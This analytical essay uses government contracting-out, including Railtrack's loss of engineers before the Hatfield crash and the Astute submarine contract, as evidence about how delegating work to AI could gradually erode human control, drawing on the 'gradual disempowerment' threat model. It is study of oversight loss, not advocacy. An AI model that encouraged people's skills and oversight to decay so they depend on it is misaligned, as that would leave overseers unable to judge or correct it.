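# What government outsourcing predicts about losing human control by delegating to AI

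## What governments lose when they contract out, and the argument about AI

Contracting out means paying an outside organisation to do work that a public body did, or could do, with its own staff. Governments contract out refuse collection, prisons, payroll systems and the design of warships, usually because they expect a lower price or want skills they lack. The public body remains formally responsible for the result, but it may lose the staff, skills and knowledge needed to do the work itself. Scholars of government call this hollowing. Ministers and senior officials must then answer for work that nobody under them can do, and perhaps nobody can judge whether the contractor does it well.

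Delegation to AI means letting an AI system handle work or decisions that people used to handle, with or without human review. Some AI researchers argue that many small delegations could add up to a loss of human control over economies and states, without a sudden takeover by machines. If this is happening, it began too recently to have a long record, but governments have been contracting out for decades. They have handed over core work step by step, sometimes lost the ability to supervise it, and sometimes taken it back at considerable cost. Their experience is indirect evidence about what could happen to people who delegate to AI.

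### The hollow state

The best-known statement of the idea is "The Hollowing Out of the State", a 1994 article by the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes. The article is openly speculative, and Saward (1997) summarises and criticises it in *In Search of the Hollow Crown*. Under Margaret Thatcher and John Major, British governments sold public industries, moved the delivery of services into separate executive agencies and narrowed the discretion of civil servants. Rhodes argued that these changes unintentionally fragmented government. In his account, more bodies had overlapping tasks, it became harder to tell who was accountable for what, and ministers risked losing political control.

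Saward agrees that hollowing, if it means anything, means a loss of capacity at the centre of government, but doubts that privatisation caused one. Ministers chose these changes and needed considerable power to carry them through. They wanted markets, and one would expect markets to bring fragmentation and weaker political control. The centre may even find it easier to divide and rule a patchwork of small agencies. This is a serious objection to a thesis about the state as a whole, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a particular department can lose the ability to do or judge particular work, because a prime minister may well gain power over the civil service while an engineering department loses its engineers.

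American scholars use a similar phrase, the "hollow state". *Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses it as a metaphor for the growing use of third parties, often non-profit organisations, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) draws on research into mental health services in four cities to discuss collaboration and contracting as two ways of managing networks of such providers. The term describes who delivers a service, but it doesn't show whether the government has become less competent. A government can rely on third parties for nearly everything and still employ people who can tell good work from bad. Counting contracts is therefore a poor way to measure hollowing. Measuring it requires examining what a public body's own staff can still do.

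### How one loss leads to the next

A public body that contracts out work can lose its expertise, its ability to oversee the contractor, and its bargaining power. It can lose one of these and keep the others for years, but discussions of outsourcing often treat them as a single loss.

Governments that contract out work usually lose expertise first. When a contractor takes over, the people who did the work move to the new employer, retire or find other jobs. The department may keep the files, but much of the skill comes from doing the work, handling unusual cases and remembering what failed last time, and the contractor's staff now gain that experience. The department's junior staff can no longer learn the work by doing it, so they don't become its next experts. The loss is mostly hidden at first because the department still employs managers who once did the work themselves.

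Oversight weakens as those managers leave. Economists analyse the relationship between government and contractor with principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. Before signing, the agent knows better than the principal how capable it is, which creates a problem called adverse selection. After signing, the agent knows better how much care it is taking, which creates moral hazard. The standard remedies are inspection, payment by results and competition between bidders, and all three require someone on the principal's side who can specify good work and recognise it on delivery. British officials call a public body with enough expertise to specify, judge and refuse work an "intelligent customer". A plainer term is "knowledgeable customer".

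Being a knowledgeable customer costs money, which is easy to overlook. *Rethinking Public Service Delivery for the 21st Century*, an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, lists the work that stays with government after it contracts out. Officials must define the service, often run a process to select a provider, and then monitor the provider. Public debate rarely covers these costs, according to the article, and barely mentions strategic harms such as the loss of core competences until there is a scandal. A department that justified the contract by its savings then has a reason to cut its remaining experts too, since they appear to duplicate the contractor's work.

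*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture in economics (2009), explains when it makes sense to buy something rather than produce it oneself, and how a buyer can lose bargaining power. Much depends on what Williamson calls asset specificity. An asset, such as a machine or a person's skill, is specific to a relationship if it would lose value in any other use. Some assets are specific from the start, but others become so during the contract. Williamson's example is skill that people acquire by doing the job. Many firms may bid for the first contract, but by the time it comes up for renewal, the firm that holds it knows things its rivals do not, so the buyer has fewer firms to negotiate with and less bargaining power.

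A switching cost is the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier or taking the work back. Hold-up is the supplier's power to demand better terms once its customer can no longer easily leave. Williamson thinks most people do what they say they will most of the time, so he does not expect suppliers to exploit that power constantly. Trouble comes when a large event that the contract did not foresee forces the parties to renegotiate with high stakes. All complex contracts have such gaps, because nobody can foresee everything. A department could therefore depend heavily on a contractor for years and see no sign of it in the price.

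Williamson's remedies are longer contracts with commitments that both sides can trust, or a single owner for both buyer and supplier. A buyer can also choose a more standard design, which more firms could supply, and accept somewhat worse performance. By 2006 researchers had published more than 800 tests of the theory, and the review Williamson cites found them broadly supportive. He complained that public policy made too little use of the theory, so the same support may not carry over to government departments.

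A hollowed department also loses its own skill as the supplier's grows, a loss Williamson does not dwell on. A buyer is supposed to be able to escape a bad bargain by doing the work itself, but that becomes more expensive each year that nobody in the department practises it.

### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that if a government could write down everything it wanted, it could get the same result from employees and from contractors. The choice between them matters because contracts are incomplete, and somebody has to decide whatever they leave open. A public body keeps the right to make those decisions when it employs its own staff, but gives it to the contractor when it contracts out.

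Their model has a manager running a facility such as a prison. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* into improving quality, which adds *β*(*i*) after its costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, and the contract can cover none of this. For society, the right amount of cost-cutting is the point where

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1,

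that is, where the last unit of effort saves just enough, after subtracting the harm to quality, to be worth making. A private contractor may cut costs without asking anyone and does not bear the harm, so it continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1. The term for quality has dropped out, and the contractor cuts too much. To gain from an improvement in quality, on the other hand, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor stops at ½*β*′(*i*) = 1, which is too early. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change and the government can find a replacement, so the employee's share of the gain is at most half and usually less. The employee does too little of either, but at least takes the harm to quality into account.

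Contractors are therefore always cheaper in this model, while quality may be better or worse. Hart and colleagues favour contracting out refuse collection, where cutting costs does little harm, and weapons, where the government can specify performance and badly wants innovation. They oppose it for maximum-security prisons, because no contract can spell out when a guard may use force. Their most extreme case is foreign policy. If a private firm ran the US State Department under contract, the government would have to pay the firm to change course each time it changed its mind about a country. In principle the firm could pay in advance for the right to collect these payments, but hardly any firm could afford to.

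The model assumes that the government and the contractor can both see how good the work is, even though they cannot prove it to a court. The government therefore knows what it is losing and can bargain over it. A hollowed-out department without experts may not know. It would still suffer the harm *b*(*e*), perhaps as an accident some years later, but could not raise it when the contract came up for renewal. The model also covers only a single contract, during which the government's knowledge stays the same, so it does not explain how that knowledge is lost.

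Hart and colleagues also describe a case in which oversight failed even though government officials worked in the building. The US Immigration and Naturalization Service hired a company called ESMOR to run a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey. ESMOR had underbid a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed, and gave them less training than the contract required. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the officials on site, and the agency had not used its powers to enforce the contract. Hart and colleagues attribute the failure to the agency's weak incentives. Their explanation does not involve a shortage of expertise, so a failure of oversight is not by itself evidence of hollowing.

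### Hold-up in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the losses combine. A department does some work in-house for 100 a year, and a contractor offers to do it for 80 a year under a five-year contract. The department accepts, its staff leave, and it saves 100 over the five years.

At renewal, the department can no longer do the work itself for 100 a year, because it would have to recruit, train and re-equip. Suppose this adds 30 a year over the five years of the next contract. The contractor can then charge almost 130 a year before it becomes cheaper for the department to take the work back. At 129 a year, the department pays 645 over the second contract, which is 145 more than the 500 its own staff would have cost had it never contracted out. The difference more than cancels the earlier saving.

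If a rival firm can take over at 80, with a switching cost of 10 a year, the first contractor cannot charge much more than 90. The department still pays less than it did at the beginning, even though it has lost its in-house capacity.

| Department's position at renewal | Its best alternative, per year | Most the contractor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Staff still in place, no rival | 100 | just under 100 |
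| Staff gone, no rival, looking five years ahead | 100 + 30 | just under 130 |
| Staff gone, no rival, looking ten years ahead | 115 on average | just under 115 |
| Staff gone, a rival ready | 80 + 10 | just under 90 |

The third row covers ten years because the cost of rebuilding is temporary. After five years the in-house cost falls back to 100, so the ten-year average is 115. A contractor therefore has less leverage over a government that can plan that far ahead than over one that looks only to the next contract.

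Keeping a few experts on staff would also limit how much the contractor could charge. Suppose the department had kept a small core team for 5 a year, and that rebuilding around it would add only 10 a year. Taking the work back would then cost 110 a year, including the core team, while staying would cost the contractor's price plus 5. The contractor could charge no more than about 105, so the department's total bill could not go much above 110. The team costs 25 over the first contract and protects the department against paying up to 100 more over the second. The team could also judge whether the rival's offer of 80 is any good, a benefit these figures leave out. A department that cannot tell may stay with a contractor it dislikes.

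All these figures are upper limits. A contractor may charge much less because it values its reputation or because the contract limits price rises. Hold-up can also mean slower work or lower quality at the same fee, which is hard for a department to notice once it has lost its experts.

### From contractors to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a related argument to whole societies. The title refers to the possibility that people lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human work in many small steps. This could happen even if each AI system did just what its owner asked.

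Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They think another reason matters more and attracts less notice, which is that institutions need people. Companies need workers, and they need customers, most of whom have money because they work. If AI systems come to do the work and the thinking more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to give them what they want. Competition then makes the change hard to refuse, since a firm or country that insists on human judgement may fall behind one that does not.

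Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more inclusive partly because they depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. A state that needed educated workers and willing recruits had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and police officers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, as an example of weak dependence. Governments that tax their citizens less also have less need to listen to them. A state that drew its revenue from AI profits and used AI for its administration and security forces might come to resemble a rentier state. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to advise on laws, draft them and carry them out.

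The other systems might not help. If people lost their wages to AI, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them.

Contracting out is only a partial parallel. A department that has lost its own expertise is weak because it depends too heavily on its contractor, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens are weak because their institutions need them too little. Both could well happen together, since people whose work nobody needs have little reason to keep up the skills to check or replace an AI system.

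The most direct connection between them is a mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train staff for it and individuals have less reason to learn it, so the money goes into AI instead. Human skill falls behind, which makes the switch to AI more likely and more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a feature of the economy, but it could also happen in a government office that stops hiring trainees because a new system is due in three years. In the example above, the cost of rebuilding would start to rise before the department had handed anything over, and before anyone knew whether the new system worked.

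Kulveit and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and historical analogy. They do not measure a decline in human influence, but they propose ways to do so, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Other writers dispute parts of the argument. Its most alarming claim is that the loss could become impossible to reverse, and the literature on government is more moderate on this point. Sitaraman (2025), in *The Secular Decline of the American State*, describes an "asymmetry of building and breaking" in which a government can quickly dismiss its experts or outsource a function, but cannot quickly recruit people with decades of specialised experience or bring the function back. On this account, repair is possible but takes years, and a state may recover only part of what it lost.

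### Four predictions

If step-by-step delegation works as these theories suggest, four things should show up in the record of contracting out, and later with AI.

1. Expertise decays. After the handover fewer people in the public body should be able to do the work or judge it, and those who remain should get worse at it for want of practice. Staff numbers are only a rough guide. It is more telling to see how people perform when they have to do the task unaided.

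2. Oversight weakens. Officials should find errors later, or learn of them from auditors, journalists and accidents. The decline should come after the loss of expertise. Where experts are still in place and oversight fails regardless, as may have happened at Elizabeth, poor incentives are the likelier cause.

3. Bargaining power falls. One would expect fewer bidders at renewal, higher prices or worse service, and customers who accept terms they would once have refused. The prediction should fail where a capable rival stands ready, and a case in which the customer had real alternatives and was held up all the same would count against the theory.

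4. Reversal gets harder with time. Taking work back after ten years should cost more and take longer than after two. If public bodies turn out to recover old functions about as easily as recent ones, hollowing is a smaller danger than it appears. If they recover them slowly but do recover them, anyone who expects delegation to AI to be irreversible needs a further reason, one that does not apply to contractors.

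## Track maintenance on Britain's railways, 1994 to 2004

Until 1994 a single state corporation, British Rail, owned Britain's main railway lines, ran the trains and employed the engineers who maintained both. John Major's government then split it up for sale. A new company, Railtrack, received the track, signals, bridges and stations. The government divided the maintenance staff into seven units, which six contractors bought. In 1995 they signed contracts to maintain the network in 35 areas.

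Railtrack became a private company in 1996, when the government sold nearly all its shares on the stock market. The state regulated Railtrack and subsidised the train operators that paid to use the track, but Railtrack hired the maintenance contractors. The case is therefore evidence about a customer that gave up its engineers, and only indirectly about the skills of civil servants.

### A track owner with few engineers

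Railtrack was deliberately set up with little expertise. The contractors received British Rail's systems for managing maintenance and most of its engineering records, as the journalist Richard Hope explained in a 2004 article based on an interview with Iain Coucher, deputy chief executive of Railtrack's successor, Network Rail. Railtrack kept very few engineers, on the assumption that the contractors would take most decisions, check their own work and answer for broad results such as minutes of delay to trains.

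The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, describes the consequences in *Network Rail* (2004). Many former British Rail engineers went elsewhere, partly because people in the industry thought Railtrack offered poorer careers. The maintenance contracts were fixed-price and "closed book", so Railtrack paid an agreed sum without a clear idea of what work it was buying. It also had no register of the condition of its assets. Some of this account rests on interviews that the consultants Mercer held in 2002, after Railtrack had collapsed, when others in the industry had good reason to blame it. The criticism of its records is less likely to be hindsight, because the poor records also deterred a potential buyer of the company.

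Coucher gave Hope an example of how this worked. A contractor on a fixed price would tell Railtrack that a stretch of line was too old to maintain and needed renewal, which came under a separate contract. Railtrack's staff, who didn't know what state the line was in, would reply that the contractor could still maintain it.

### The broken rail at Welham Green

On 17 October 2000 an express from London to Leeds derailed at 185 km/h on a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield. Four people died and 70 were injured. The outer rail had shattered under the train, and one 35-metre length broke into more than 300 pieces.

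The cause was rolling contact fatigue. A train's weight rests on small patches where its wheels meet the rails, and each wheel presses and drags on the steel as it passes. After enough wheels have passed, hairline cracks that an inspector may not see open in the surface. Engineers call the damage gauge corner cracking when it forms at the rail's upper inside edge. At first the cracks grow only a few millimetres below the surface. If nobody grinds them out or replaces the rail, the surface can flake, and some cracks turn downwards and may eventually snap the rail.

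Engineers knew about rolling contact fatigue, and about the curve at Welham Green, before the Hatfield crash. British Rail's researchers had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s, according to the engineer Roger Kemp in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's own specification did not guard against it well enough. The North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local history that draws on a book by Adrian Gray, says that Railtrack's engineers reviewed the whole East Coast Main Line early in 2000 and put Welham Green among the highest priorities. It adds that new rail arrived on 28 April and lay beside the track for the six months before the crash. The prosecutor at the later trial said the fault was discovered 21 months before the accident, while Bradley's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*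 gives 11 months.

An independent board oversaw the official investigation. Its interim findings appear in the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002). The train was travelling at the permitted speed over a rail that was already on record as being in poor condition and needed either replacement or a speed restriction.

The people who needed to know about the rail did know, so lost expertise does not explain that failure very well. Gray blames work that overran elsewhere and a reluctance to slow trains, which arose because limiting delay was Railtrack's most important target. Inspection was also difficult because staff on the curve could see an approaching express only about four seconds before it reached them, so they often looked at the rail from the side of the line.

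Railtrack's supervision of its contractor, Balfour Beatty, shows the loss of expertise more clearly. Kemp quotes the final official report, published in 2006, on two of the Railtrack managers responsible for the region. One found discussions of track work too technical to follow. The other, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators that he or she knew nothing about railway engineering or railway safety. The investigators concluded that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. A court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million (later cut to £7.5 million) and Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, £3.5 million for breaking safety law.

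### Slowing trains across the country

After the crash Railtrack had to work out how many other rails were about to break, but it could not, and it had no register to consult. The ultrasonic equipment in use did not appear to have been developed to find this kind of crack, according to BreakingNews.ie's account of the second interim report by the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Days after the accident the regulator had described the problem as not yet fully understood, according to The Independent's *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*, so even a track owner with a full staff of engineers would have struggled for a while.

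Railtrack responded to the Hatfield crash by imposing hundreds of speed restrictions and replacing large amounts of track, and the timetable collapsed. The National Audit Office counted 7.9 million minutes of delay in the last three months of 2000, compared with 3.4 million in the same months of 2001. The average share of trains running on time fell from 88 per cent before Hatfield to 77 per cent in the years after it.

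In January 2001 a minister told Parliament that the Health and Safety Executive considered Railtrack's measures appropriate to the risk, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. By 2004, however, the National Audit Office was reporting that the government and both regulators thought the speed restrictions might have been too widespread and lasted too long. The audit office attributed the restrictions to Railtrack's poor knowledge of its assets and to managers' fear of prosecution. Both judgements can be right. If a company does not know which of its rails are cracked, it is sensible to slow trains on all the suspect ones, but passengers are then delayed because of its ignorance.

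A committee of MPs drew a similar inference within weeks. According to Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000), the committee found it hard to understand why the emergency repairs were needed if earlier maintenance had been adequate, and concluded that Railtrack itself lacked confidence in how it managed its contractors. Nearly two years after the crash, the investigation board was still asking Railtrack to start installing systems that would show it basic facts, such as the number of track defects, and retain them when a contractor changed.

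By then Railtrack was insolvent, and in October 2001 it entered administration, a process supervised by the court. The government set up Network Rail, a company without shareholders, to take over from it. Network Rail made the only bid and took over a year later. It had based its bid largely on Railtrack's figures of around £4 billion a year for running, maintaining and renewing the network. Within six months of taking over, it raised the forecast to more than £6 billion.

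### Why maintenance became more expensive

Railtrack expected private firms to cut the cost of maintenance by 30 per cent. The first contracts assumed this saving and set a fixed price that fell over time, so for some years Railtrack appeared to be saving a lot of money. The contractors cut their combined maintenance staff from about 18,000 to about 12,000 by 1999. Coucher told Hope that the contractors were still losing money by 1997 or 1998, and that maintenance was beginning to suffer.

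Prices jumped when the second round of contracts began in 1999 and 2000. Coucher said this was because contractors could for the first time base their bids on what the work had actually cost them, and because the Rail Regulator, who oversaw Railtrack's charges and performance, had decided to double the penalties for poor performance. Railtrack often could not afford the new prices, so in many areas it agreed to pay contractors their costs plus a margin and carried the risk of penalties itself. Costs then rose faster, and performance dipped in the summer of 2000 because, Coucher said, contractors no longer had any incentive to maintain the track. In 2003–04 maintenance cost £1.32 billion, 50 per cent more in real terms than in 1995–96. Some of that increase came after Hatfield, when inspections became more frequent and the network needed extensive repairs.

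This may have been hold-up, since Railtrack had no workforce of its own to fall back on, or contractors that had been losing money may simply have raised their prices to cover their costs. Coucher gave no figures on contractors' profits or the number of rival bidders, which would be needed to tell the two apart, and he was defending a decision to take the work away from these firms. It is clearer that Railtrack was badly placed to negotiate. After years of closed-book contracts it could not easily tell a fair price from an inflated one, and cost-plus terms suit a customer that can judge for itself how much work is necessary.

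### Taking the work back

Network Rail at first kept the contractors. Under its New Maintenance Programme, which grew out of a review after Hatfield, its own engineers would decide what work to do and when, and contractors would carry it out. Coucher conceded that this worked very well in East Anglia. Contracting out to firms overseen by a customer that understood the work was therefore a real alternative, though Network Rail tried it only briefly.

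In June 2003 the company also took over maintenance in the Reading area, with more than 400 staff, partly to learn what the work really cost. Two more areas were to follow. The transport secretary, Alistair Darling, said the company had found that the cost of the same job could vary by as much as 60 per cent between similar parts of the country (Hansard, 2003).

On 24 October 2003 Network Rail (2003) announced that it would take maintenance back from seven contractors in all 20 contract areas. It promised consistent standards, better safety for track workers and lower costs. Contractors would still renew track and signals, where Network Rail saw a competitive market. Four days later Darling told the Commons that the change would contribute to a saving of up to £300 million a year within three years.

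Some people doubted the case for bringing all maintenance in-house. Tim Collins, speaking for the Conservative opposition, pointed out that Network Rail had justified its first transfers as a way to compare in-house teams with private ones, and was now abolishing the private ones. This was a real drawback, since a company that does all its own maintenance has no contractor in Britain to compare itself with. *Building* reported that the chairman of Jarvis, a contractor that had just given up its maintenance contracts, thought a change of employer would make little difference. According to Railfuture's *Re think on track*, the Rail Regulator, Tom Winsor, called Network Rail's own record on maintenance and efficiency far from satisfactory.

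The transfer went quickly. By July 2004 some 16,000 staff had moved to Network Rail, along with 600 depots, more than 5,000 road vehicles and 11 training centres, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*. This was quick mainly because the skilled people still existed and moved with their work. British law protects employees' terms when their work passes to a new employer, and most of them wanted to stay on the railway. All but 14 of the 3,250 staff at Jarvis transferred, as did all but one at Reading.

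Network Rail therefore had to merge the staff of seven companies into one organisation rather than train a workforce from nothing. Coucher said he personally read every new job description. Network Rail left most of the heavy machinery with the contractors and paid them to look after it for another year while it decided what to buy.

Some skill had still disappeared. Coucher spoke of a loss of "corporate memory" when the contractors cut a third of their staff. The National Audit Office recorded a shortage of engineers, which Network Rail blamed on firms that had hired from one another and trained few beginners. Network Rail recruited engineers from other industries, such as road building, and retrained them. The contracts had lasted less than nine years, so many people trained by British Rail were still in mid-career. After 25 years, far fewer would have been left to transfer. One reversal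 is not enough to establish how quickly taking work back gets harder with time, but it suggests that the age of the remaining experts matters a great deal.

### How much Network Rail saved

No later audit isolates what insourcing saved. The closest evidence is in Network Rail's *Annual Return 2009* (2009), which gives an assessment of the company's efficiency over the five years to March 2009 alongside the savings the regulator had assumed.

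| Type of spending | Saving assumed by 2008–09 | Saving achieved | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 35% | 31% | In-house from 2004 |
| Renewals | 30% | 24% | Mostly contractors |
| Day-to-day running costs | 30% | 28% | In-house throughout |
| Overall | 31% | 27% | |

Annual maintenance spending fell by £167 million in cash terms, from £1,271 million in 2004–05 to £1,104 million in 2008–09, and by more after inflation. Savings on the scale Darling described are therefore plausible, but they took longer than three years and had several causes. Network Rail credited insourcing along with restructuring, renegotiated contracts, new machinery and better inspection technology. Renewals, which stayed contracted out, did worse than maintenance, but this is at best weak evidence that insourcing saved money, because Network Rail blamed the shortfall partly on steel, copper and fuel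 prices.

The fall is also measured from an unusually high starting point. *Regulating Network Rail's efficiency* (National Audit Office, 2011) reports that spending on maintenance and renewals together in 2003–04 was 137 per cent above its average for the four years before Hatfield, partly because Network Rail was clearing a backlog. Some of the fall would have come anyway as the backlog shrank. The regulator estimated that in 2008 Network Rail was 34 to 40 per cent less efficient at maintenance and renewals than the best railways in Europe, the same gap as in 2003. Network Rail disputed whether the figures were comparable. Its own records could not settle the dispute, because its data on the cost of individual jobs were still patchy seven years after it brought the staff back.

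The track did get better, and in 2008–09 Network Rail recorded 164 broken rails, the fewest ever, which it attributed largely to more rail grinding, ultrasonic testing from trains and continued renewal. Much of this took money as well as skill, and Kemp notes that the more intensive programme required a 200 per cent increase in subsidy.

### Money, fragmentation and penalties

Underinvestment is another possible explanation for what went wrong, besides lost expertise. British Rail estimated that it had to replace about 800 km of track a year to keep the network in a steady condition, but in most years it replaced less. The rate had been falling for 15 years before Hatfield. Darling told MPs that it dropped to about 300 miles (480 km) a year in the run-up to privatisation and 200 miles (320 km) afterwards, while the number of trains rose. Railtrack would have inherited worn track however many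 engineers it employed. But underinvestment does not explain why Railtrack had no register, or what happened at Welham Green, where Gray records that the rails dated only from 1995 and their replacements were already on site.

Kemp puts more weight on fragmentation. Whether a rail cracks depends on the shape of the wheels, the suspension and weight of the trains, the profile of the rail and the number of trains that pass. After privatisation, different companies owned the trains, ran them, owned the track and maintained it. Kemp argues that nobody was responsible for how wheel and rail worked together, and that the official inquiry concentrated too much on the maintenance contractor. He concedes that British Rail had not managed this especially well and had never mentioned rolling contact fatigue in its specifications for new trains.

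This explanation overlaps with hollowing. The break-up of British Rail moved the engineers and also ended an arrangement that let every department consult the same research centre. Because the government fragmented the railway and hollowed it out at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the British case how much harm each would have done alone. Fragmentation probably better explains why so many rails cracked, while the loss of engineers and records better explains why the owner could not find the cracked rails.

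Penalties for delay best explain why a rail that engineers had marked as urgent stayed in place, since replacing it meant closing the line and protecting it meant slowing trains. They also contributed to the jump in contract prices. The investigation board asked the regulators to remove any conflict between service targets and safety. But penalties don't explain why Railtrack later slowed trains at hundreds of sites and kept the restrictions in place. It had to pay heavily for the delays, so it would have had a strong reason to lift the restrictions sooner if it had known which rails were sound.

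### Problems that remained in-house

In February 2007 an express derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria because of faulty points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. One passenger died and 28 others were seriously injured, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) in its interim *Rail Accident Report* (2007). Network Rail's own staff now did the inspections, and they had missed one. According to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*, the investigators also found that the company did not fully understand the design, maintenance and inspection of a key component, the stretcher bar. After a later derailment at Eastleigh, RAIB (2021) observed that the local in-house unit was not managing its track maintenance effectively.

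The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator, interviewed maintenance managers from every region for *Network Rail's approach to Maintenance* (2022). It found that local teams managed performance by informal methods that relied heavily on individual experience, and shared little with one another. Managers could not directly link a piece of maintenance to its effect on the track, so they inferred whether it had worked. They received conflicting data at different times in the same week, and did not review old plans to see what they could improve. The regulator concluded that Network Rail was underperforming because it depended on individuals rather than on a system, and required its regions to produce plans to fix this. Eighteen years after the engineers came back, Network Rail would still have lost much of their knowledge of maintenance if they had left.

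## Submarine design in Britain's Ministry of Defence

Unlike Railtrack, which began with few engineers, Britain's Ministry of Defence had hundreds of people who could design a nuclear submarine. It ran that workforce down before finding out how much it still needed them. In March 1997 it signed a contract that made a private company responsible for designing the Astute class, a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarine. By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late and the contract price had risen 53 per cent, according to National Audit Office figures quoted by RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011) is the fullest account of what went wrong. The ministry commissioned it, and it relies heavily on interviews with ministry and shipyard staff, but it criticises both sides.

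### When the ministry designed its own boats

Until the 1990s the ministry was the "design authority" for its submarines, meaning it had the competence and the right to decide what a design must contain and to approve changes. Its engineers and naval architects drew up the initial design and supplied the reactor and most of the major equipment. A shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, then did the detailed design and built the submarines. About 50 ministry staff worked in the yard, checked quality, and could approve small changes on the spot. A separate team recorded what each job cost and used the figures to estimate the price of the next submarine.

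People learned this work by moving from one submarine to the next. In the three decades after Britain's first nuclear submarine entered service in 1963, the country built 26 more, all but three at Barrow.

All this expertise was expensive, and the ministry suspected that the yard had made excessive profits on the Vanguard class, the missile submarines that came before Astute. Conservative governments wanted a smaller state and expected a prime contractor, a firm that runs a whole project and hires the other companies, to manage the yard and its suppliers more cheaply than officials could. Under a new policy that RAND describes as "eyes on, hands off", the ministry abolished the overseers' organisation and the one that inspected finished boats, leaving four people at Barrow. Its corps of naval constructors stopped recruiting.

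Only one British company, VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard, had recent experience of designing and building nuclear submarines. To attract a rival, the ministry offered a single large contract for the design, the first three boats and several years of support. GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, put in a lower bid. In June 1995 it bought VSEL, so the two competing teams had the same owner. The ministry kept them apart, continued the competition and chose GEC's bid. GEC's defence business became part of BAE Systems in 1999.

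### Judging a promised saving

The negotiations over Astute's price show how hard it is to be a knowledgeable customer without experience of what is on offer. GEC planned to use three-dimensional design software, while earlier teams had used flat drawings and wooden mock-ups. The ministry had a large spreadsheet of costs from the Vanguard class, but it could not use them to estimate how much the software would save, because no British firm had designed a submarine with it. The ministry assumed the saving would be large, and GEC agreed in principle.

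The software made the design more expensive. Barrow had begun using such tools for an oil-supply ship and for amphibious ships, which are far less densely packed than a submarine. Both sides assumed that designers could install the software and start work, but the American submarine builder Electric Boat had already found that a general design tool needed extensive changes to suit a particular submarine and shipyard.

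The software would have been new even to a ministry that had kept all its old staff. But experienced staff could have asked someone who had tried it, or set money aside in case it didn't produce the expected saving. Instead, the reserve for unexpected problems fell from £451 million in GEC's first proposal to £133 million in the contract, about 5 per cent of the price. RAND considers 10 to 15 per cent normal for a complex project. The ministry also assumed that only four of the submarine's 13 major systems would need a new design, but ten were new or extensively modified.

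Lost expertise only partly explains the ministry's mistake in signing the contract. The agreed price of £2.4 billion was lower than the ministry's own estimate, so officials had reason to doubt it. An election was approaching, and fear that a new government would cancel the project added to the pressure to sign. The ministry might have signed even with many naval architects on its staff.

### Paying for pipe

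The payment terms are a clearer example of poor judgement. The contract paid the yard as it installed pipes, electrical cables and ventilation ducts. These are easy to count, but where they should go depends on the finished design. To collect the payments, the yard installed them before the drawings were complete, and it later had to rip many of them out. Someone who had supervised the building of a submarine would probably have foreseen this.

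Fifty overseers in the yard would probably also have noticed the wasted work early. The ministry had only four there and no effective system for tracking progress. The problems surfaced only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract was signed, when the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

RAND doubts that the ministry could have done much even if it had known sooner. The ministry had given up design authority, and any change it demanded might have entitled the contractor to more money. Hart and colleagues describe this problem, in which a contractor decides whatever the contract leaves open. The ministry had tried to leave little open by writing some 13,000 technical requirements, a few of which specified individual fasteners, but some of them conflicted. It was reluctant to settle these conflicts in case it had to pay for what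 it decided, and GEC had too few experienced people to settle them itself.

### How skills lapsed on both sides

The ministry had expected its experts to follow the work into industry, as many railway engineers had done, but many of them retired or changed careers. GEC had to assemble a design team at Farnborough, near London, far from the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard class. Relations between the two sites were poor after the takeover.

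Barrow had also lost much of its skill. Almost 20 years had passed since the design of the Vanguard class, and employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The surface ships it built in the meantime kept some people in work but gave them little practice at submarines. Suppliers of specialised parts had left the business when orders stopped. The evidence is about organisations, because nobody tested individual engineers before and after the gap, the way researchers now test doctors and programmers who use AI.

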